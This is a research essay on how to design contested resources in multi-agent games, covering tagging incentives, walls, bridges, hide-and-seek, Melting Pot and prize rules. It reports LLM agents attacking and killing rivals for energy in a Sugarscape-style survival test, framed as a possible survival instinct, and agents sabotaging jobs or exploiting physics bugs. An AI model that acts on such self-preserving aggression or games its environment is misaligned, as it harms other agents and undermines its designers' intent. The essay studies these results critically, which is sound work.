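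The measures need some adjustment for teams. Suppose six agents collect 10 apples each and six collect none. Equality is 0.5 whether the successful agents are all on one team or split evenly between two, even though one team collects every apple in the first case and the teams tie in the second. Equality is therefore worth calculating between teams as well as between agents. Similarly, peace should be broken down by who tagged whom.

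### When it pays to remove a rival

Tagging a rival benefits the shooter if it gains more apples while the rival is away than it gives up while aiming. Suppose twelve agents share 1.2 apples a step equally, so each gets 0.1. Aiming takes 5 steps and a time-out lasts 25. The shooter gives up 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 apples by aiming. The absent rival would have picked 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 apples, which the other eleven agents now share. The shooter gets only 2.5 / 11, or about 0.23 apples, and the ten agents that did nothing get the rest, so the shooter ends up with fewer apples than if it hadn't fired.

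If the shooter belongs to a team of six that pools its harvest, the team gets six of the eleven shares, or about 1.36 apples, and gives up at most 0.5. Pooled rewards can therefore make conflict worthwhile for a team, even though they remove the reasons for competition between teammates.

In general, if there are n agents, k of them pool their harvest, aiming takes c steps and a time-out lasts L steps, tagging pays when

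k × L > c × (n − 1)

In the example, the right-hand side is 55. A single agent reaches 25 and a pair reaches 50, so both fall short, but a team of three reaches 75. With two players, as in Gathering, tagging is worthwhile whenever the time-out lasts longer than aiming takes.

The supply doesn't appear in this condition because doubling the number of apples doubles both the gain and the loss from tagging, as long as the agents can still pick them all. Once there are more apples than they can pick, the gain disappears. If a resource is already scarce, lengthening the time-outs or enlarging the teams should therefore encourage tagging more than cutting the supply further would.

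The sum leaves out several things that would matter in a real game:

- Shots can miss, the victim or its teammates can shoot back, and a wide beam can hit the shooter's own side.
- Teammates can pick some of the apples the shooter gives up. If all the agents still in play share the full supply, the team's loss while one member aims is 0.27 apples instead of 0.5.
- Apples don't arrive evenly. When a patch is bare, an agent has nothing to pick and loses nothing by aiming.
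- With fewer pickers, more apples grow back.
- Agents compete mainly with their neighbours. If two agents share a patch that yields 0.2 apples a step, removing one gives the other an extra 2.5 apples.

The last three may explain why selfish agents in the commons game learned to tag, even though a lone agent is better off not tagging according to the calculation. They began tagging when apples were very scarce, which is when an agent gives up the least by aiming.

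Perolat and colleagues also measured the incentives directly by mixing agents that tag with agents that don't. After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers collected more than non-taggers in every mixture, so in equilibrium everyone tags. But the average harvest was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers. Some conflict helped the group by protecting the apples, but individual incentives led to more conflict than was useful.

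### One grove or many

Two teams competing for the same supply may never meet if it is spread over a large map. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, used two layouts of the commons game. The smaller map has a single dense grove in the middle, chosen to "force two agents to interact". They used the larger map, which has many scattered groves, for a game with three agents. The central grove is a sensible design, but its effect on contact still needs measuring, because they were testing ways to make training more efficient and didn't compare how often agents met on the two maps.

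Crowding can also produce a stalemate. Smith and colleagues started from a version of the game in which two agents could remove each other in the same step. Some pairs learned to do this repeatedly and collected nothing, so the researchers changed the rule to prevent it.

Suppose two teams each count their own points and split a site's yield equally if both go there. A central site then attracts both teams only if half its yield is more than the full yield of the best alternative. If the centre yields 10 and an outlying site yields 4, both teams should go to the centre, where each gets 5. If the centre yields 6, a team whose rival is already there does better at the outlying site, where it gets 4 instead of 3. The teams then stay apart, as in the single-field example.

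Zhang, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Meta Representations for Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to occupy sites of different sizes, where an agent earns more on a larger site with fewer others on it. The groups varied in size, including 6, 9, 12 and 15 agents. The researchers expected agents to learn to head for the large sites in small groups and to keep away from each other in large ones. They reported rewards but not distances, so the results don't show directly how far apart the agents stayed. Still, a penalty for crowding makes each agent's reward depend on its rivals while giving it a reason to avoid them, so it is a poor choice for a designer who wants to see trade or fighting.

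Moving apples closer together also changes the supply if they regrow as in the commons game. An apple regrows ten times as fast on a spot with five apples nearby as on a spot with one or two. Breaking up a large grove into pairs of apples would make the agents meet less often, but it would also leave them with much less to eat. If they then fought more, or less, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was fewer meetings or less food. For a fair comparison, the designer would adjust the regrowth rates until a fixed set of non-learning agents harvested the same amount in both layouts.

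### Walls, entrances and exclusion

Perolat and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested the effect of walls. Three of their maps have apples in the same places. The first walls off four regions with one entrance each, the second adds two more entrances to each region, and the third has no interior walls. All twelve agents could tag. The easier it was to keep others out of a region, the more unequal the harvests were.

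On the map with single entrances, the agent that first learned to defend a region took most of the rewards for a long time, but the others eventually caught up. The others never caught up on a fourth map, where one enclosed region had denser apples that grew back faster. Learning first gave no lasting advantage on the map with several entrances or the one without walls. If one team can seize the best region early, a contest may therefore measure which team first learned to guard an entrance. Giving each team an equally good region, or swapping their starting positions, would reduce this problem.

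In another experiment on an open map, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It learned to patrol a small territory, where it kept the apples growing, and it collected more than the others, who depleted the apples on most of the rest of the map. This fits the economic argument that an owner has a reason to preserve a resource because nobody else can take what it leaves. It also shows that an agent can keep others out without walls if it can tag them and they can't tag it.

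More recent results suggest that walls alone may not be enough. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a collection of fast research games, trained agents on three versions of the apple harvest. One is open, one has rooms with a single entrance that one agent can defend, and one has rooms with two entrances that take two agents to defend. The researchers also varied how much each agent benefited from apples that others picked:

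| Map | Return if agents keep their own apples | Return if others' apples count a quarter as much | Return if all apples count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 70 | 420 |
| One entrance per room | 71 | 191 | 338 |
| Two entrances per room | 69 | 136 | 342 |

Agents that cared only about their own apples did badly on all three maps. With a small amount of sharing, they did much better on the walled maps but hardly any better on the open one. Walls didn't help the selfish agents, possibly because Guo and colleagues used one neural network for all the agents in their main training runs, which may make it harder for one agent to specialise as a guard. In the commons game, each agent had its own network.

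Guo and colleagues also mixed agents trained to share with agents trained to be selfish. On the open map, a single selfish agent severely reduced the others' harvest by taking the last apple in each patch. When each room had one entrance, more than one selfish agent was needed to cause that much harm. A lone agent that has stripped one room has to find the entrance to the other before it can do more damage.

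The more entrances a room has, the more agents a team must take away from harvesting to keep the other team out. A room with two entrances must therefore be worth more to a team than a room with one to justify the extra guard. Two entrances also test coordination, since guarding one does little good if a teammate leaves the other unguarded. If only one team could exclude the other, the contest would be more lopsided and less informative about how either team responds to an equal.

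### Scarcity among language-model agents

Reinforcement learners start without knowing what a beam is for. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about hunger, war and sharing, so they may attack or help each other without first learning from experience that doing so benefits them. Three studies have tested language models under scarcity, and the results differ widely.

#### Too many agents for the capacity

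In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents that cannot attack one another repeatedly decide whether to try to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. The resource could represent charging points, a wireless channel or a shared compute budget. If demand stays within capacity, the agents that tried gain a point and the others lose one. If too many try, the scores are reversed.

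The agents run on small, old language models with 124 million to 410 million parameters. Each model sees how many agents tried in recent rounds and predicts the next number. A separate program converts the prediction into a probability, q, that demand will fit. An agent with disposition p then tries with probability

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

An agent follows the prediction if p = 1 and does the opposite if p = 0. Johnson compared versions with identical or different models, with fixed or changing dispositions, and with or without a rule that lets agents form groups.

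When the capacity was below about half the number of agents, the simplest version overloaded the resource least. When it was higher, the versions with different models and changing dispositions did best and hardly ever overloaded it. Letting agents form groups reduced overload when capacity was scarce (by about 12 percentage points when there was room for two agents) but tended to increase it when capacity was plentiful. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent in neither group, which prevented them from all trying to use the resource at once.

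Johnson concludes that more sophisticated agents can make scarcity worse. The comparison favors the simplest agents, which try at random with a probability already set to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With seven agents and room for one, each tries with probability 1/7, and they overload the resource in about 26% of rounds. The agents that could form groups overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, but they had not been told the capacity. Some of them were also bound to behave badly. If a model predicts a 10% chance that demand will fit within capacity, an agent with p = 0 tries 90% of the time, and three such agents alone would overload a single place in 97% of rounds.

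Johnson also finds that some agents do very well while the system fails. When the resource had room for only one agent and agents could form groups, those that followed their predictions won 84% of the time. But agents win an overloaded round by staying away, so most of these wins must have come from not using the resource.

The experiment therefore shows little about how capable agents would behave if they understood the situation. Johnson cites work by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game, and reports that larger models did worse there too. Stronger models have since replaced all three. The more useful lesson for team contests is that the effect of a resource's capacity depends on how many agents act together. If each team sends three agents at once, a capacity of three or four lets in one team but not both, so the teams have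 to take turns or compete. A capacity of two shuts out any team that moves as a block, and a capacity of six removes the conflict.

#### Half as many jobs

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents spend energy on every token they generate. Their models have roughly 4 billion to 9 billion parameters, and larger models use more energy per token. Agents earn energy by correctly answering multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and those that answer the same question correctly split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy stops until another agent donates some. In each round, the agents recommend actions to each other and then choose independently whether to attempt a question, donate energy or do nothing. Depending on the version of the prompt, each agent's goal is to maximise either its own energy or the group's total.

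Hansen and colleagues ran each setting five times for up to 30 rounds. Cutting the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round didn't cause a general collapse. Under the competitive prompt, the three smaller models stayed active in every round and still earned more than they spent. The two larger ones ran out of energy in every run, as they had with 12 jobs. With 6 jobs, agents chose the same job as another agent 17.2 times per run, up from 12.8. Removing the discussion while keeping all 12 jobs raised the figure to 21.0, partly because more agents remained active.

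Six jobs for five agents was only mild scarcity. The agents had fewer of the most valuable jobs to choose from, but there were still enough jobs for each agent to have one. Comparing supply with demand would have shown this in advance. A harsher test would offer five agents two or three jobs.

In a separate experiment, agents could spend 10 units to sabotage a job so that it paid nothing. One agent did so four times, only under the competitive prompt. This is weak evidence of restraint, because sabotage also used up the agent's turn and earned it no energy, so agents told to maximise their own energy had little reason to choose it. The experiment also used the full 12 jobs, so it provides no evidence of what the agents would have done when jobs were scarcer.

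The goal in the prompt made a much clearer difference to donations. In the main experiment, the supply of jobs was the same under the competitive and cooperative prompts, but agents donated only under the cooperative one. With that prompt, 29% of the Gemma4-E4B agent's actions were donations. Almost all donations went to the two larger models, and the smaller models sometimes ran out of energy as a result.

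#### Two agents with nothing to eat

The most aggressive behaviour appears in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). Its simulation is based on Sugarscape, a model in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Agents spend one unit of energy to stay still and two to move, and they die when they run out. They can share energy with other agents, or kill them and take their energy. The instructions describe these rules but don't tell agents to survive.

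In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no source of more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Only GPT-4o attacked in more than 80% of trials, although the paper's abstract reports rates that high "in the strongest models". GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the models that never attacked.

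Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence to the instructions: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. They think the change in GPT-4o suggests that its earlier attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. The model may instead have been continuing a story about starvation, and the extra sentence may have changed what kind of story it seemed to be.

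There were probably too few trials to support either reading with confidence. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and one of six with it. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect.

### Scarcity, instructions and available actions

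In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues changed the supply of apples while leaving the actions and rewards the same, and agents attacked more when apples were scarce. This is good evidence that scarcity can cause aggression among agents that learn from reward. The studies of language models don't isolate the effect of scarcity this way. Masumori and Ikegami didn't report a version of the two-agent test with plenty of energy, so it is unclear how much less GPT-4o would have attacked under those conditions. In a longer simulation where energy sources grew back, GPT-4o agents still attacked occasionally.

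The actions available to agents matter at least as much. Without a beam, agents in the commons game used up the apples, and Johnson's agents could only crowd each other out. Masumori and Ikegami told their agents they could "attack and kill" others for their energy, and the form agents filled in each turn had a line for naming a victim. They found similar behaviour with milder wordings, such as "attack" alone, but all the wordings still presented attacking as one of a few possible actions.

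What an agent gained or lost by a hostile act also differed. In the Sugarscape-style simulation, an attack had no stated penalty, didn't use up the agent's move, and could bring in up to 20 units, enough to stay alive for about 20 more steps. In the Energy Society, sabotage used up a turn and brought in nothing. We would expect more hostility in the Sugarscape-style simulation even if the agents had no survival instinct and only compared gains and losses.

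But costs and benefits can't be the whole explanation, because five of the eight models never attacked under the same scarcity and with the same prompt. Their training must have given them different tendencies. This makes language models less suitable than reinforcement learners for testing whether a resource is scarce enough to produce conflict. Two teams running on a model that rarely attacks may stay peaceful even when the design gives them strong reasons to fight.

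A better experiment would use one model and separately vary the energy supply, the stated goal and the penalty for attacking. For example, two agents could start with 20 units of energy each, in a world with either no other energy or a source beside each agent. The prompt could tell them to maximise their own energy, tell them to maximise the total, or give no goal, and an attack could either use up a turn or not. Running 50 trials of each of the twelve combinations would take 600 short games. If agents attacked as often with a source beside them as without one, scarcity would not be the reason. It would also help to let agents steal energy without killing, because otherwise the experiment can't show whether they would have preferred to do so.

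## Placing objects that both teams need

Some objects that both teams need, such as a key or a narrow bridge, can't be divided between them the way a grove of apples can. A contested object of this kind has a location, at most one holder at a time, and rules for how it changes hands. A designer can adjust how far the object is from each base, how many there are, how long it takes to capture one, and whether holding it earns a reward continuously or once. It also matters whether agents can move, lock or destroy the object, and whether a team can reach its goal without it. The same choices arise outside games, for example with a file in a shared codebase that only one agent may edit at a time.

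### A road with room for one truck

In 1960, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published an experiment in which two players ran rival trucking companies, Acme and Bolt. The quickest route for both included a one-lane road. If their trucks met there, one had to back up. Either player could take a longer road but would lose 10 cents, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. In one version neither player had a gate on the one-lane road, in another only Acme had one, and in a third both did. Acme could close its gate when Bolt's truck approached, wait for Bolt to back up, then reopen it and drive through.

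Together, the players earned most with no gates, less with one and least with two. With one gate, the player who controlled it did better than the other, but PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* points out that even the player without a gate did better than players did when both had one. *The Face of Bargaining* reports the same order for a two-person bargaining game. Players had the most difficulty agreeing when both could make threats and somewhat less when only one could. They maximised their payoffs only when neither could.

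Even without a gate, a player can block the lane by parking a truck in it, but that holds up the player's own delivery too. A gate lets the player block the lane with less delay to that delivery. A second gate doesn't cancel out the first, because it lets the other player retaliate just as easily. So a designer who wants conflict can get it by giving both teams an easy way to block, but the teams will produce much less than they otherwise would. Scoring by margin would hide this loss, as it did in the farm-and-raid game.

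The players were people, who may have closed their gates out of pride or anger. The experiment therefore only suggests how agents that maximise a reward might behave.

### When it pays to block

The value of blocking a route depends on the length of the detour. Suppose each team has three carriers that take loads across a bridge, and crossing takes 10 steps each way, so each carrier delivers a load every 20 steps. Either team can post one carrier on the bridge to keep rivals off while its teammates cross freely.

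If the detour takes 16 steps each way, each blocked carrier delivers a load every 32 steps. Over 160 steps, the blocked team delivers 15 loads instead of 24, so it loses 9. The other team gives up the 8 loads that its guard would have carried, so blocking improves its margin by 1. If the detour takes only 14 steps each way, the blocked team loses about 7 loads, and the other team would do better to have its guard carry loads.

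In general, if each team has k carriers, blocking improves the margin when

detour time / bridge time > k / (k − 1)

The detour must be more than twice as long as the bridge route for teams of two, more than 1.5 times as long for teams of three, and more than 1.2 times as long for teams of six. The University of Bamberg's *Bamberg Trucking Game*, a later version of the trucking experiment, has detours 50% longer than the short road, which is exactly the break-even point for teams of three carriers in the bridge example.

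If teams count only their own deliveries, blocking never helps a team in this example, because the bridge has room for everyone. In the trucking game it could help, because clearing the lane let the player's own truck through. If there is no detour, whichever team seizes the bridge can stop the other completely, so the match may be decided within its first few steps.

### Contest the middle or stay at home

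In the next example, each team moves as a single group. The bases are 20 steps apart, with a mine halfway between them. Each team also has a smaller mine 4 steps behind its own base, out of its rival's reach. Capturing a mine takes 5 steps, and the match lasts 100 steps. A team scores 1 point per step for holding a small mine and 2 for holding the middle mine. If both teams go to the middle, each holds the mine for half the remaining time.

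A team that stays at home holds its mine for 100 − 4 − 5 = 91 steps. A team that has the middle to itself holds it for 100 − 10 − 5 = 85 steps and earns 170 points.

| A's plan | A's points if B stays at home | A's points if B goes to the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 91 | 91 |
| Go to the middle | 170 | 85 |

If each team counts only its own points, it should do the opposite of its rival, as in the single-field example. Now suppose the middle mine yields v points per step. Going to the middle then earns more than staying home if 85v > 91 (v > 1.07) when the middle is uncontested, or if 42.5v > 91 (v > 2.14) when it is contested. Both teams stay home if v is below 1.07, and both go to the middle if it is above 2.14. Between those values, each team's best plan depends on its rival's.

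These thresholds depend on the length of the match. In a 30-step match, a team can hold its home mine for 21 steps and the middle mine for 15, and the thresholds rise to 1.4 and 2.8. A middle mine that pays 2.5 would attract both teams in the long match but only one in the short match. A designer who shortens matches to save computing time may accidentally remove the contest.

Scoring by margin again draws both teams to the same place, here for any v above 1.07.

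Capture time matters most when the object isn't exactly in the centre. Suppose the middle mine is 8 steps from A and 12 from B. If capturing takes 5 steps, A needs until step 13, and B arrives at step 12, just in time to interrupt. If capturing takes 3 steps, A has finished by step 11. The more distant team can interrupt only if

its travel time − the nearer team's travel time < capture time

If a captured mine can't be retaken, a short capture time lets the nearer team take it very early in the match. A longer capture time, or a rule that lets teams retake the mine, gives both teams a reason to go there.

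### Boxes and ramps

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes the best-known case of learned agents competing over movable objects, OpenAI's hide-and-seek. One to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers, and the agents are trained through self-play. At each step, hiders receive +1 if they are all hidden and −1 if any of them is visible, and seekers receive the opposite. The world contains boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents can drag an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of each game, and neither team earns rewards during that time.

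Agents get no reward for touching the objects. Even so, their use of them went through six stages:

1. Hiders ran away and seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes together or against walls and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers learned to use ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. Ten million games later, hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.
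5. After 380 million games in total, seekers learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.
6. Hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building.

Agents can ride a box by exploiting the game's physics. They can push themselves along even when they aren't on the ground, and a box they are gripping moves with them. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Some hiders also found a way to leave the play area while shielding themselves with boxes.

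Boxes alone were not enough to produce this sequence. When one hider faced one seeker without walls, only two stages appeared, and the hider ran away using boxes as movable shields. With random walls, one hider and one seeker went through all six stages. One likely reason is that boxes are far more valuable when they can block doorways, since the hider needs fewer of them to shut the seeker out. Larger teams reached four stages even without walls.

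The rules for moving and locking objects changed how hiders kept the ramps from seekers. In a simpler version with one enclosed room and ramps that agents couldn't lock, hiders dragged the ramp into the room and blocked the doors with boxes. In the main version, Baker and colleagues also tried giving each agent its own lock, instead of locks that any teammate could undo, and they list this among the changes that can drastically increase the experience agents need.

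The boxes also gave teammates a reason to divide the work. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes during the preparation period than a hider working alone, and teams of three locked 36% more. These gains are fairly small, since each member of a three-hider team locked, on average, less than half as many boxes as a lone hider.

#### Adding food

Baker and colleagues then put food in the centre, which hiders could eat only while all of them were hidden. The hiders learned to build their shelter around it. In another version, each piece of food disappeared when a hider ate it and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square, so the shelter had to enclose the whole square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as those of the play area, hiders learned to do this after 15 billion samples. At a fifth, they needed 45 billion, and at a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small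 shelter. A team can therefore ignore an object because the site is slightly too big to defend.

A third version removed the reward for hiding. Seekers earned points by collecting food scattered over a large central area, and hiders lost the same number. The hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation period, when the seekers couldn't move, and trapped them there with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but guarding two opponents took far less work than guarding 50 pieces. If one team has a head start, the designer should keep the other team out of reach until it can move.

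### Flags and hills

A flag differs from a box in that players must carry it somewhere to score. DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents, also from 2019, played such a game at a superhuman level. Baker and colleagues note that DeepMind trained them with dense rewards that evolved over time and with population-based training, which develops many agents side by side and replaces weak ones with altered copies of stronger ones.

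Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of games for testing agents with unfamiliar co-players, includes a later, simpler version of capture the flag. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a team can score only by bringing the opposing flag to its own base while its own flag is there. Taking the rival's flag therefore also prevents the rival from scoring. If each team has the other's flag, neither can score until one recovers its own, so a team has to both attack and defend.

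However, agents acting at random rarely capture a flag, so they have little to learn from. Agapiou and colleagues suggest adding smaller rewards to get training started, including 5 points for picking up the opposing flag and 3 for returning one. They trained the game's test opponents with these rewards. Agents that had not trained with those opponents scored close to random against them, so the game shows more about how hard it is to learn to capture flags than about how flags affect agents' behavior.

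King of the Hill, another Melting Pot game, needs no extra rewards. The teams compete to control a central region, which a team does when at least 80% of it is in that team's colour. Players colour the ground by firing their beam at it, so even unskilled players sometimes make progress. This is probably why the game is easier to start learning than Capture the Flag.

The colour of the ground also affects fights. A player's health can rise to 3 on its own team's colour but falls to 1 on the other team's, and players can't walk across the opposing colour without repainting it. The team that holds the hill therefore has the advantage in fights there, which gives both teams a reason to arrive early and makes it harder for the losing team to come back.

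Some of the test opponents were rewarded only for hitting rivals while their team controlled the hill. They learned to enter the opposing base and shoot players as soon as they appeared. Much of the fighting moved to the base, where targets were easiest to find. A designer who wants teams to meet at an object should reward them for holding it, not for hitting opponents.

### Walls that pay their owners

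In Melting Pot's Territory games, the contested objects are walls. There are no teams, so each player claims walls for itself by painting them. Once the paint dries, a wall gives its owner 1 point with a probability of 0.01 per step. A rival can repaint it, and two hits from a beam destroy it permanently. Two hits also remove a player for the rest of the game, and that player's walls become unclaimed.

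In *Melting Pot 2.0*, paint takes 25 steps to dry, and the wall earns no points for anyone during that time, so each seizure wastes 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 points on average. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes the original version, in which the delay was 100 steps and a seizure wasted 1 point. A long delay makes late raids pointless for a player who counts only its own points, because the paint won't dry before the match ends. It is less of a deterrent when players are scored by margin, since repainting a rival's wall immediately stops the rival from earning points from it.

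The layout can suggest who should own what. In Territory: Rooms, players start in separate rooms, so they can share the walls peacefully if each stays in its own room. A player that breaks into a neighbour's room may gain a lot but leaves its own undefended, which gives other players a reason to invade. Leibo and colleagues reason from the rules that this could spread into a wider conflict, but this is not a measured result. In Territory: Inside Out, players start around the edge of a randomly generated maze of walls and move inwards. They soon meet and have to settle new borders in every game.

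The walls gave players something to fight over, but whether they fought also depended on whom they had trained with. Some players claimed moderate territories and mostly tolerated their neighbours. Agapiou and colleagues trained another player alongside some that earned extra reward for firing at others. This player received only the ordinary reward, but it too became aggressive and frequently invaded its neighbours.

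### A safe zone that nobody fights for

Agents that all need the same place may still have no reason to fight over it. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) tested a circular safe zone like those in battle-royale video games. Agents lose health outside the zone, which moves and shrinks until it disappears. They can also hit each other and collect items that restore health. Fanti trained eight variants, four with two individual agents and four with two teams of two.

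The agents learned, with varying consistency, to follow the zone and collect the health items, but they mostly avoided combat. The average number of kills stayed below one per game in every variant. In two of the solo variants, agents stopped attacking when an opponent came within reach. In most of the others, Fanti thinks they learned to spread out to avoid being killed.

The rewards help to explain this. In the two peaceful solo variants, agents earned 1 point for each step they stayed alive, and the game ended when only one was left, so killing the opponent also stopped the killer from earning points. In another solo variant, the game continued until both agents were dead. Although Fanti classes this variant as less competitive, agents there almost always attacked an opponent within reach, and kills were more common than in the other solo variants.

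The most competitive variants added 100 points for a kill and subtracted 100 for dying. Fanti discounted later rewards by 1% per step, so surviving for another 100 steps was worth about 63 points. A fight that an agent wins with probability p is worth 100p − 100(1 − p) points. In the solo version of these rules, an agent would therefore do better to keep away and survive those 100 steps than to fight immediately, unless its chance of winning was above 82%.

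The zone also gave agents little reason to fight. It had room for everyone for most of the game and vanished at the end, so driving out a rival secured a place only briefly. A zone that shrank until it fitted only one team, then stayed that size, would be a better contested object. Fanti suggests that fighting might still appear with more training on the final phases. This is possible, since each variant had only 10 million steps, while hide-and-seek agents needed 31.7 billion frames to reach their fourth stage.

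### Encampments, cities and relics

Organisers of programming contests have to make objects worth fighting over without knowing what strategies the teams will use. In MIT's Battlecode, entrants write the code that controls an army of robots. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Battlecode 2013 Gameplay Specs* (2013) set a minimum of five encampment squares per map. To capture one, a soldier must stay still for a fixed time, when it can't attack, and then it turns into a building. The building might heal nearby robots, fire artillery or generate power. The team gains a lasting benefit but loses a soldier, and its rival can take the square by destroying the building.

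Each encampment a team owns raises the price of its next capture. If the first costs C, a team that owns n encampments and has no other captures under way pays C × (1 + n) for the next one. On a map with six encampments, a team pays C + 2C + 3C = 6C to take three and 21C to take all six. If one team has four and the other has one, the next costs the leader 5C and its rival 2C. Having several objects with rising prices therefore makes it harder for an early lead to become total control than having one object at a fixed price.

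Battlecode's rules also keep teams from settling behind their own encampments. A soldier must be able to reach the enemy headquarters by turn 200 of a game that normally lasts at most 2,000 turns. A team can also win by researching a "nuke", which the organisers included for extreme stalemates, so a rival that only defends will eventually lose. The researching team is open to attack because its headquarters can't produce soldiers during the research.

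Every official map is symmetric, so neither team starts nearer to the best squares. Stone Tao, an organiser of the Lux AI contest, explains in *AI Competition Design* that fair maps reduce the effect of luck, so organisers need fewer matches to rank the entrants accurately.

In the first season of Lux AI, teams build the objects themselves. Workers collect fuel and build city tiles, and the team with more tiles at the end wins. Workers can't enter a square that contains an enemy worker or city tile, so both can serve as walls. *Emergent Collective Intelligence From Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes trained agents that built cities in long rows to keep enemies out. Their workers also learned to stand in diagonal lines and advance together, and when one died, another took its place.

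The diagonal is efficient because workers move only up, down, left and right, and so can't slip between two rivals who touch at a corner. Ten workers in a diagonal line across a corner of the map close off 45 squares, while two straight walls of five close off only 25. The agents developed this formation without any rule or reward for it, although their early training rewarded basic skills such as building cities. Chen and colleagues found that it generally became more common as training went on, which suggests that the agents had learned it rather than lining up by chance.

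In the contest's third season, teams have to find relic points before they can occupy them. Hiding an object makes scouting worthwhile. It can also let a team learn from its rivals' movements, because a group that stays in one place may have found something. On a symmetric map, a team that finds one object knows where to look for the object's mirror image on the other side.

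## Choosing between races, shared prizes and score differences

Two teams that both need a bridge or a relic may still ignore each other if the prize gives them no reason to care who holds it. Four prize rules are common:

- In a reward race, the first team to reach a goal takes the whole prize.
- A shared prize goes to both teams in proportion to their performance.
- A margin rule pays each team its own points minus its rival's.
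- A win rule pays a fixed amount to the team with more points, however narrow its lead.

Suppose the teams work on separate tracks, where neither can touch the other or anything the other uses. Under the margin rule, a team's best plan is the same against every rival, as in the earlier example of the two caves. The other three rules can make a team's best plan depend on its rival even on separate tracks, but only if effort is costly or some plans are riskier than others. (How a team divides its winnings among its members is a separate question.)

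### Races

If one plan always reaches the goal soonest and has no added drawbacks, a team in a race should follow it against any rival. The race then ranks the teams without giving either a reason to watch the other. They do have a reason if they can obstruct each other, for example by parking on a bridge, or if they can copy each other. A team that sees its rival's route can skip some exploring, so the rival has a reason to hide the route. The teams may also be able to bargain, for example by trading help in the early stages.

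Putting racers on one map doesn't ensure that they interact. *Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (Choe, Sullivan and Suárez, 2024) describes several games set in Neural MMO, a simulated world where many agents forage, trade and fight. In Race to the Center, the first agent to reach the middle tile wins. Trained agents reached it so easily that the winner depended largely on starting position, since some had to travel twice as far as others. In King of the Hill, teams of eight must seize the middle tile and hold it for a set time. Between trained teams, the tile changed hands several times before the game ended.

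These games differ in more than the prize, since King of the Hill is a team game with fighting, but the prize probably matters too. A race to a tile ends when somebody arrives, whereas requiring a team to hold the tile gives its rivals time to respond.

### Winning and maximising the margin

Suppose a safe plan earns 10 points, a gamble earns 16 or 0 with equal probability, and the rival is certain to score 12.

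| Plan | Chance of winning | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | −2 |
| Gamble | 1/2 | −4 |

A team that wants to win should gamble, while one that wants the largest margin should play safe. If the rival were certain to score 8 instead, the safe plan would win every time and the gamble only half the time, so a team with either goal should play safe. Rewarding the win therefore creates strategic dependence, because each team's best plan depends on how strong its rival is, and each has a reason to find that out. The teams still aren't engaged, since neither acts on the other or on anything both need.

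A win rule can produce a cycle even between teams that never interact. Suppose both teams have the same three plans. Farming always earns 10. Mining earns 20 with probability 0.4 and 9 otherwise. Smuggling earns 15 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. Farming beats mining in 60% of matches, mining beats smuggling in 64%, and smuggling beats farming in 60%. Under the margin rule, mining is best whichever plan the other team picks, because its average of 13.4 is the highest.

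The same reasoning applies during a match. Under a win rule, a team that is behind near the end should take risks and the leader should avoid them. Teams can only do this if they know the score, so a designer can strengthen the effect by showing the score or weaken it by hiding the score.

The win rule gives a badly outmatched team no reason to prefer one plan over another. Against a rival certain to score 20, the safe plan and the gamble both lose every time, so learning stalls, as it does against a much weaker rival. Under the margin rule, the safe plan would still be 2 points better on average.

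### Shared prizes and the Tullock contest

The standard model of costly competition for a prize is the Tullock contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Team A spends effort x and team B spends effort y. Each unit of effort costs 1 point, and a team's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If the prize is worth V to team A, then

A's payoff = V × x / (x + y) − x

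The same formula applies when the teams divide the prize in proportion to their efforts, because half the prize is worth as much on average as an even chance of winning all of it.

Team A should add effort until one more unit raises its expected prize by exactly what that unit costs, which is when

V × y / (x + y)² = 1

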